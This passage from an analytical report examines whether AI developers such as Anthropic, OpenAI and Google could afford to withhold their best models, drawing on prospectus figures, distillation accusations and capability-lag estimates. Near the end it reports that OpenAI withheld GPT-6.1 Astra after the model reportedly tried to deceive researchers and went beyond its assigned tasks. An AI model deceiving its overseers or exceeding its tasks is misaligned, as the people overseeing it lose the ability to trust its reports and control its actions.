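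A handful of cases can show that an owner can last without selling, or can fall behind despite ample funds, but not how often either happens. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having outside customers. Google had some of the world's best engineers and Renaissance had some of the best mathematicians, so both might have done well under almost any policy. None of these owners had a technology that could do most of the research on its own successor, so the cases provide little evidence about whether such a technology could make up for the missing customers.

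## What company accounts show about the need for revenue

Renaissance paid for its research by trading and Google paid for its chips from advertising, but Anthropic has neither business. On 26 October 2026 it published the first detailed account of how a frontier developer without such a business funds its work. The account appeared in a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. A prospectus usually contains audited accounts for complete years and unaudited ones for the months since, so an auditor has probably not checked the 2026 figures in full. They are still better evidence than the leaks outsiders previously relied on, because a company is legally liable for serious errors in its prospectus.

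### What Anthropic's customers pay for

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives the computing shares for the two half-years. The last column comes from an amended filing of 2 November, covered in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, between April and June, then made a loss in the third quarter. CNN Chile attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under Anthropic's long contracts, and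 to a $2 billion non-cash charge for donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit that quarter too.

Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can swap for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion at a fixed share price for the swap and the shares then triple in value, the notes are worth about $3 billion, and the company must record the extra $2 billion as a loss under accounting rules. The company pays no cash, although its other shareholders end up owning a smaller part of it. Much of the remaining loss seems to be accounting too. For the nine months to September, CNN Chile lists another $10.4 billion of expenses that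 came mainly from the way Anthropic has to record its financing deals with partners. Despite the net loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half.

Customers already pay for nearly all of Anthropic's current research. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents, or about $10.7 billion in total, after partner fees and marketing as well. Computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion, which left up to about $4.8 billion towards staff and other expenses. A year earlier, Anthropic kept only 2 cents of each dollar after the same deductions, so investors had to pay for the research.

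A company that kept its best systems to itself would lose revenue, but it would also avoid the cost of serving customers. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Free public access made up the rest. Each dollar of computing spent on paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If Anthropic could use that money to buy more computing at the same price, it would gain several times as much research computing by serving customers as it would free up by turning them away.

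A developer can't always turn revenue into computing capacity quickly. Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When chips are as scarce as they have been at Anthropic, a developer can expand its research this month by turning customers away, while the revenue from serving them would buy cheap capacity only a year or more later. A developer therefore loses least by withholding its systems only briefly. If Anthropic had withheld its systems, it would also have avoided much of the expensive short-term capacity it bought in the third quarter to meet customer demand.

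### How long the cash would last without sales

Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September 2026. In the New York Times article *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) calculated that its contracts for computing and other infrastructure total as much as $807 billion. Spread over ten years, that is roughly $80 billion a year. With no revenue, Anthropic's combined $132 billion or so would cover about 1.6 years of those payments.

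The payments rise and then fall, so that calculation is too simple. Of the $895.4 billion of commitments in Anthropic's amended filing, about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. If the larger amount includes the smaller one, Anthropic has to pay about $378 billion in the 39 months from October 2027, an average of $116 billion a year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) puts nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, which averages about $30 billion a year. The years just before 2031 would be the hardest to get through without customers.

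Stopping sales would do little to reduce these payments, because many of the contracts charge for capacity whether or not Anthropic uses it. The company would also still have to pay its staff. In the first half of 2026 its costs were about $14.7 billion, excluding share-based pay and donations. Around $3 billion of that, or $6 billion a year, went on things other than computing, marketing and partner fees.

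With those costs included, Anthropic would have $56 billion left after the first year. It would then be spending about $122 billion a year, so the money would run out five or six months later. This assumes that it honours every contract, but it can leave one of the largest, with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. That contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

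The stock market listing in November raised much more. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each and placed another $26 billion of shares privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That comes to about $105 billion before fees. News reports give a total of more than $107 billion, which includes shares that the founders sold for themselves.

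The table shows how long Anthropic's money would last from the end of September 2026. It assumes that payments on the SpaceXAI contract stop at the end of June 2027 and that the published schedule includes the full contract. The last two rows show what would happen if Anthropic kept selling but its revenue never rose above the $81 billion a year it had reached by the end of October (*Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026).

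| Case | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| No sales, flat payments of $80 billion a year | 20 months |
| No sales, published payment schedule, $6 billion a year of other costs | 17–18 months |
| The same, but leaving the SpaceXAI contract | 21 months |
| The same, with the listing money but keeping the SpaceXAI contract | 28 months |
| The same, with the listing money and leaving the SpaceXAI contract | 36 months |
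| Sales continue without growth, no listing money | 37 months |
| Sales continue without growth, with the listing money | Beyond 2030 |

With the money from its listing, Anthropic could therefore withhold its model for about two to three years, if it were willing to spend everything it has. That might be long enough for a company that expected the model to earn money in some other way by then. But Anthropic could last longer by selling, even if its revenue stopped growing, and its revenue is still growing.

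Several other contracts have conditions that could reduce what Anthropic owes. Anthropic pays Nscale, a data centre company, only for capacity that Nscale delivers and Anthropic accepts. It can end most of its contract with another supplier, Lambda, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time. These conditions mostly protect Anthropic against suppliers that fail to deliver, so they wouldn't help it much if it lost its income. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters found in an earlier draft of the prospectus that about 80% of the planned spending could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use. If Anthropic owed only 80% of the published schedule, its money would last between 20 and 21 months without the listing, almost the same as if it left the SpaceXAI contract.

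The bill could exceed $895.4 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), that figure excludes $125–150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's, because those deals contain no fixed amounts.

Restricted release would not help much. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic served only those five, and they kept paying at October's rate, its revenue would be about $20 billion a year. Without the listing money, this would extend the 17–18 months by less than three months. Anthropic hasn't named the five, and some may be software companies that resell access to many users, in which case serving only five customers would not keep access restricted.

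A developer that had planned from the start to withhold its best systems would never have signed contracts this large, because it would need no capacity for customers. At the pace of the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research computing costs about $12 billion a year. With another $6 billion a year for staff and other costs, $132 billion would last more than seven years. But Anthropic's spending on research computing grew about fivefold in a year. If it doubled every year, the money would last a little over three years, and the $105 billion from the listing would add less than one more.

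Contracts for computing are a risk even for a company that keeps selling its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast early in 2026 that if the company bought enough computing for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

### Whether investors would replace the customers

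Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes, so they could probably stop selling the company's systems even if other shareholders objected. They could also keep the money from the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic can use it for general corporate purposes, including computing and hiring. But without sales, the company would find it much harder to raise another $100 billion.

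Early in October 2026, prospective investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Revenue had grown by 47% in the latest quarter, down from 144% in the previous one. If slower growth was enough to cut the valuation by a quarter, ending sales altogether would presumably cut it far more, unless investors had strong reasons to believe in what the company was building.

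Anthropic's other sources of money also depend on its business. Google has promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line and can borrow up to $77 billion more through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Borrowing all of this would extend the no-sales cases in the table by roughly nine months to a year, if the lenders still allowed it. According to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), the investment firm Blackstone expects credit agencies to rate Anthropic just below investment grade even with its present sales. Further borrowing would therefore be expensive.

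Some of Anthropic's suppliers borrow as well. In one kind of deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. If Anthropic gave up its revenue, lenders would worry about whether it could pay the rent, and they might refuse to finance the next batch of chips. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if this financing becomes unavailable, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Losing capacity would lower Anthropic's bills, but it would also take away the computing power that withholding its best systems was supposed to free for research.

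Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the nearest test of whether investors will support a developer without customers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, the company said it would release no product until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in almost every field. Investors raised its valuation from $5 billion to $30 billion within months, when it had about 20 employees.

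SSI raised more money in July 2026, when Nvidia bought a stake. SSI said the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). After two years, SSI had still shown no product or public demonstration, but Nvidia agreed to invest only after SSI gave it rare access to the research, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports. A developer that withholds its model can thus show it privately to a few investors, who can then judge it without sales figures.

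Reports disagree on how much SSI has raised. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. But The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* says SSI had already raised more than $3 billion before the Nvidia deal. Nvidia and SSI haven't disclosed the size of that deal. Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors, which would make Nvidia an unusual investor.

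Even $7 billion would cover only about two months of Anthropic's computing bill at the third-quarter rate. SSI can work with so little because it isn't trying to match its rivals' spending. Sutskever argues that progress now depends more on new ideas than on more data and chips. If he is right, a developer could withhold its work for years with the amount of money investors have already been willing to provide. SSI hasn't yet shown publicly that he is right. Globes reports claims by unnamed experts that SSI's model can keep learning while people use it, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested this.

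Investors may also be losing patience. Globes reported in August that some were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and that one, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within days. SSI's record so far suggests that investors will give a famous scientist several billion dollars and at least two years without sales, but it isn't evidence that they would give anyone $100 billion a year on the same terms.

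### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI hasn't published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's, so outsiders rely on leaks and its executives' remarks. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. That November, Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Both figures are old for such a fast-changing company, and some of its plans have shrunk since. The Insider notes that OpenAI's $100 billion deal with Nvidia became much smaller.

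OpenAI expected to need the $115 billion even after counting its income from customers. The Paypers cites a source who put its revenue at $50 billion a year in October 2026, with a projected rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. Without that income, its need for outside money would be several times larger. For now, OpenAI is trying to increase the use of its cheaper models. It has cut their prices and told investors that it may cut them again.

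Google and Meta could afford to withhold their best systems for much longer. The accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, show that its operations generated about $165 billion of cash in 2025, mostly from advertising. Meta's generated about $116 billion. Anthropic's commitments also average $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Alphabet could pay that and have about $50 billion left, although it would have to give up most of its other investment. Meta would have to use all the cash from its operations.

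Both companies already have plans for the money. Together with Amazon and Microsoft, they planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Much of this pays for data centres that serve advertising, cloud computing customers and the companies' own products, so only part of it is available for research on new models. Hindustan Times reports that Meta was also seeking to raise as much as $95 billion in October 2026, so even its very profitable advertising business no longer covers all its plans.

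Google has a further advantage if it withholds its best model, because it earns money from other developers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion with Google, mostly for Google's chips, and Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic. Google would lose its own model sales, but it could still earn money from Anthropic, whose customers would indirectly help pay for Google's research.

However, advertising income can depend on AI. Google's comes partly from people using its search engine, and many of them could switch to a chatbot if it gave better answers. Google might therefore have to put a model nearly as good as its best one into search to protect the income that pays for its research. Meta can keep its best models to itself more safely, since people visit its social networks mainly to see what other people have posted.

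### What a state could pay

A state that wanted to build AI without customers would pay for it from taxes or borrowing, as the United States did for the atomic bomb and the Apollo programme. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, found that each programme at its peak took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is now a little over $30 trillion a year, so the same share would be about $125 billion.

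The $725 billion that the four companies planned to invest in 2026 is almost six times as much, and more than 2% of GDP. The gap is even larger in absolute terms. The whole Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 prices, or roughly $34 billion today, about half of what Anthropic has to pay in a single year. The Manhattan Project outspent everyone else working on nuclear weapons, but a government programme on the historical scale could no longer outspend the private companies.

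A government wouldn't need to match the whole $725 billion to replace the revenue from one developer's customers. Anthropic used at least 66% of its computing for training, research and its own work in the first half of 2026. If that share stayed the same, about $77 billion of the $116 billion a year it has to pay for computing from late 2027 would go to those uses. A government spending 0.4% of GDP could cover that and the company's staff costs, with more than $40 billion a year to spare.

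Sustaining this spending would be harder than starting it. Spending on Apollo stayed near its peak for only a few years in the mid-1960s and fell quickly even before the first Moon landing. A programme to stay ahead in AI has no comparable end point, and its costs might keep rising each year while rivals paid theirs from sales. If research costs doubled every year from $77 billion, they would pass $125 billion in the second year and reach about 1% of GDP in the third.

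## What selling access gives away to rivals

A rich company or a state may be able to afford to withhold its best model, but doing so lengthens its lead only if rivals have been learning from the access it sells. The worked example used invented numbers, assuming that withholding cut the rival's spillover from 0.8 to 0.2 a month. Developers have published estimates of how often rivals copied their models, and independent testers have measured how far behind rivals are, but nobody has measured how far behind they would be without access.

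### How a rival trains on another model's answers

To distil a model, a rival collects the model's answers in areas where it wants its own model to improve, such as programming. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful. In eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* (2026), the security researcher Florian Tramèr compares them to a maths book that shows every step instead of only the solutions. A rival can also have the stronger model grade answers from the rival's own model, then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Either way, the rival's model mainly gains the abilities that the requests drew out.

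### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter of 12 February 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes the letter but does not give the scale of the alleged free-riding. Google complained that an unnamed actor had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.

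Anthropic has published much more detailed figures. Those for February come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the later ones come from its September report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
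| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
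| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the three developers it accused in February got access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It identified them from internet addresses and account data, and in some cases other companies, which it doesn't name, had seen the same actors on their own systems.

The US government has since backed the accusations. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier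 AI Models* (2026). Their advisory makes it more likely that the campaigns took place, but it may not independently confirm the volumes, because the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own evidence.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That defence doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's accusation by late February (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Moonshot rejected a separate accusation in July from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3. CyberScoop notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this.

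Even if the volumes are right, they measure how much data rivals collected, not how much it helped them. They do suggest the rivals had plenty. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil one of its own models into smaller ones.

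A developer can reduce this leak while still selling access. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90–99% less data, according to EconoTimes, though these are early results that Anthropic measured itself. A 90% cut would leave a rival in MiniMax's position with 10 billion tokens, still more than DeepSeek used, while a 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion. Rivals can also buy other people's recorded conversations with a model, which developers find harder to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

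### How much a student model gains

DeepSeek published the most direct comparison in January 2025, in its paper on its reasoning model R1. It trained several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. It also trained a separate copy of one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning without a teacher. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

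| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student taught by R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| The same student after its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student taught by R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Having a teacher closed 78% of the gap between training alone and R1 on AIME, 47% on MATH and 43% on GPQA. None of the students in the table matched R1, as Sen and colleagues assumed about distilled models. The smallest student gained much less, so a rival still needs a good model of its own to start from.

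Distillation is probably less useful for copying a competitor than DeepSeek's experiment suggests. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use all of its written reasoning, which developers of closed models often hide from customers. A rival at or near the frontier would also do more reinforcement learning of its own than DeepSeek did on its small student model.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power this kind of distillation saves. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models seems to have cut the computing needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by far more. But a distilled model can do well on a few tests and poorly elsewhere. As evidence of broader ability, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts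 for at most a sixfold saving.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. On these figures, distillation narrows the gap between the richest developers and the rest but does not close it.

### How far behind the followers are

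Open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. In October 2025 the average was about three months. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

The lag is longer for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the open-weight GLM-5.2 with older closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks on a company network, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the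 lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026.

We can't tell from these lags why the followers are behind. Suppose two followers both trail by four months. One copies each of the leader's new models by training on its answers, while the other does its own research with a tenth of the leader's computing power. Withholding new models would set back only the first. Epoch AI leans towards computing power as the explanation for Chinese developers' lag, because it thinks both the lag and their disadvantage in total computing power have stayed about the same.

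Release dates can also make copying look faster than is possible. Z.ai released GLM-5 six days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and many people on social media called it a cheap alternative. Six days was far too short to copy Opus 4.6, and Fast Company Middle East says there is no suggestion that Z.ai did so. GLM-5 also scored almost nine points lower than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the average gap between open and closed models.

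In July 2026, Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 model performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested how well K3 could exploit flaws in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 76% for the leading American models. Those models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none.

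The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so a rival could collect Claude's answers about programming but very few about attacking software. The testers had switched those blocks off for the American models. On this reading, K3 lacked hacking ability because Anthropic was already withholding that ability while selling access to the rest.

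Epoch AI finds that followers lag by six to seven months in hacking and four months in general. If blocking answers about hacking explains the whole difference, it added two or three months to the lag. But Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reading photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, and developers have no reason to block questions about furniture. Followers may be weaker at some skills, or may not have trained for them as hard. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls, which could explain part of K3's general strength without distillation.

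### What rivals learn without being customers

Epoch AI describes several ways knowledge can spill over to rivals even if they don't buy access. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs. Rivals can also rebuild a system from what its owner says about it. And once they know that something works, they may put far more effort into doing it themselves, as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, lost much of its lead within a year even though Google DeepMind withheld it. DeepMind entered it in a competition in late 2020 and described its design only in outline. Within about seven months, before DeepMind published the details, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, although the last ten points were presumably the hardest to gain. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold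 took about half as much computing to train. The team could not have distilled AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind had not given them access to it.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024, and several developers followed within months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 came four months after o1 but did not fully catch up. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

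Epoch AI doubts that this kind of spillover can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. The leader can learn from followers too, especially if they publish their work. Still, withholding a model stops this spillover only if the leader also keeps quiet about what the model can do and doesn't lose staff.

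### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to a real test of withholding a model. Anthropic gave it a restricted release in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, so most rivals had no access to it. If access matters a great deal, those rivals should have taken longer to match it than to match models sold openly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found it to be the second model to complete one of its long attack simulations. AISI ranks the jumps by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest it has seen. OpenAI must have started training GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement, so it can't have relied much on copying Mythos Preview.

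Open-weight models took longer to catch up. Kimi K3, released in July, completed an attack simulation in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models on public sale did so in six or seven. In October Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That means March or April, so GLM-5.3 had at best just reached the level of Mythos Preview.

| Leader's model | Access | Follower | Lag |
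|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Open sale | Llama 3 405B, open-weight | More than a year |
| o1-preview | Open sale | DeepSeek-R1, open-weight | 4 months, without fully catching up |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Open sale | GPT-5.2, closed | 23 days |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Open sale | GLM-5.2, open-weight (hacking only) | 4–7 months |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted | GPT-5.5, closed (hacking only) | Less than a month |
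| Mythos Preview | Restricted | Kimi K3, open-weight (hacking only) | 3 months to a first, unreliable success |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted | GLM-5.3, open-weight (hacking only) | About 6 months or more |

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview, which had a restricted release, about as quickly as it had matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which anyone could buy. Open-weight models lag Mythos Preview by about six months or more, which is near or above the top of the range for models on open sale. A lag of that size could mean that restricting release had no effect or that it added a few months.

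Mythos Preview is a weak test for other reasons too. Rivals could learn from GPT-5.5 from late April and from Fable 5 by mid-June, so they lacked a close substitute for only a few weeks. Anthropic had also publicly described what Mythos Preview could do. A jump that large would probably have taken longer to match under any access rules. Holding back one model also doesn't stop rivals from learning from others in the same family. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Anthropic argued in June that Alibaba's distillation of Claude would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview.

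### How many months withholding might save

How much a company gives away by selling access depends on who its nearest rival is. Without that access, a rival with similar computing power and its own strong research would probably lose at most a month. Such rivals have been matching each other within weeks, usually with models they were already training.

A follower with much less computing power depends more on the leader's answers. The difference between the hacking lag and the general lag suggests that losing those answers would set it back two or three months, if blocked answers explain the difference. Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power distillation saves allows for a longer setback. Assume that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs to a third, and that the effective computing behind the best models, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold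 a year. A threefold increase then takes 12 × log 3 ÷ log 10 months, so losing distillation entirely would set the follower back by about 5.7 months. Slower growth would make the setback longer. In practice, the setback would probably be shorter, because the follower could still distil older models or those of other developers.

Losing access would therefore plausibly set such a follower back one to six months, and two or three seems most likely. Added to the present general lag of four months, that would leave the follower five to ten months behind. The estimate of one to six months also fits a true monopolist better, because its rivals are all well behind it. But the monopolist gains those months only once, because the follower can then keep pace through its own research unless the leader also speeds up or the follower runs short of money.

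Rivals can also hire the monopolist's staff or break into its computers, whether or not it sells access. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies (cited in The Washington Times, 2026).

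## What AI developers have withheld, and what their researchers expect

Losing access to the leader's models would probably set a weaker rival back by a few months, so a leading developer has a commercial reason to withhold them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used models that the public couldn't buy. None of them said it was protecting a lead, and most of the reasons they gave concerned safety or security.

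### The models of 2026

The table lists the main cases. The dates of first known use mostly come from the developers' announcements, so staff had probably been using the models for some time before those dates.

| Model | First known internal use | Who had access at first | Stated reason for withholding | Sold instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By April | Staff and 11 organisations | Too good at finding security flaws | Weaker Claude models, then Fable 5 |
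| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 7 August | Staff | Possible "critical" hacking ability | GPT-5.6 |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | By 10 August | Staff | None reported | Fable 5 |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 14 August | Staff | An exploratory model, not meant for release | Fable 5 and its successors |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | By 1 September | Staff | None reported | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By late September | Staff | Did not stay within its instructions and permissions | GPT-6 Astra |
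| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | By 30 September | Staff, vetted security experts and the US government | Possible misuse by hackers | Earlier Gemini models |

The organisations that received Mythos Preview included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June, although the US government briefly forced the company to suspend access that month, according to Arab News.

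Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, in a report on the risks of its models. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. The company said it trains many exploratory models that it never intends to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic considered Model 2 noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

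Four days before that report, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased "research version" of Claude that had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published what he believes is a proof of the hypothesis, which he developed with Claude. *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, by Eisenstadt and Metz, quotes an MIT researcher who checked the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other checks. It isn't clear whether Alpöge used the version from August, or whether either version was Model 2.

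OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal model had solved a 90-year-old problem about how fluids move. OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in October the company published 722 papers of the model's results but did not release the model.

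Accounts differ in how serious they make GPT-6.1 Astra's faults sound. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. According to reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, Altman told CNBC that the model was only slightly worse on some safety tests and that OpenAI was being extra cautious. Both could be true, since a company might regard occasional deception as a small decline in a test score.

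Thousands of Google employees were already using Gemini 4 Argon when Google announced it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Google promised its own teams and trusted security experts a version that doesn't block hacking requests. General customers later got a version designed to refuse them.

### How long the models stayed off the market

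| Model | Status by December 2026 | Time from first known internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | On general paid sale since mid-October | At least half a month |
| GPT-6 Astra | On general sale since September | About a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general sale reported; Fable 5 on sale since June | At least 2 months to the sale of Fable 5 |
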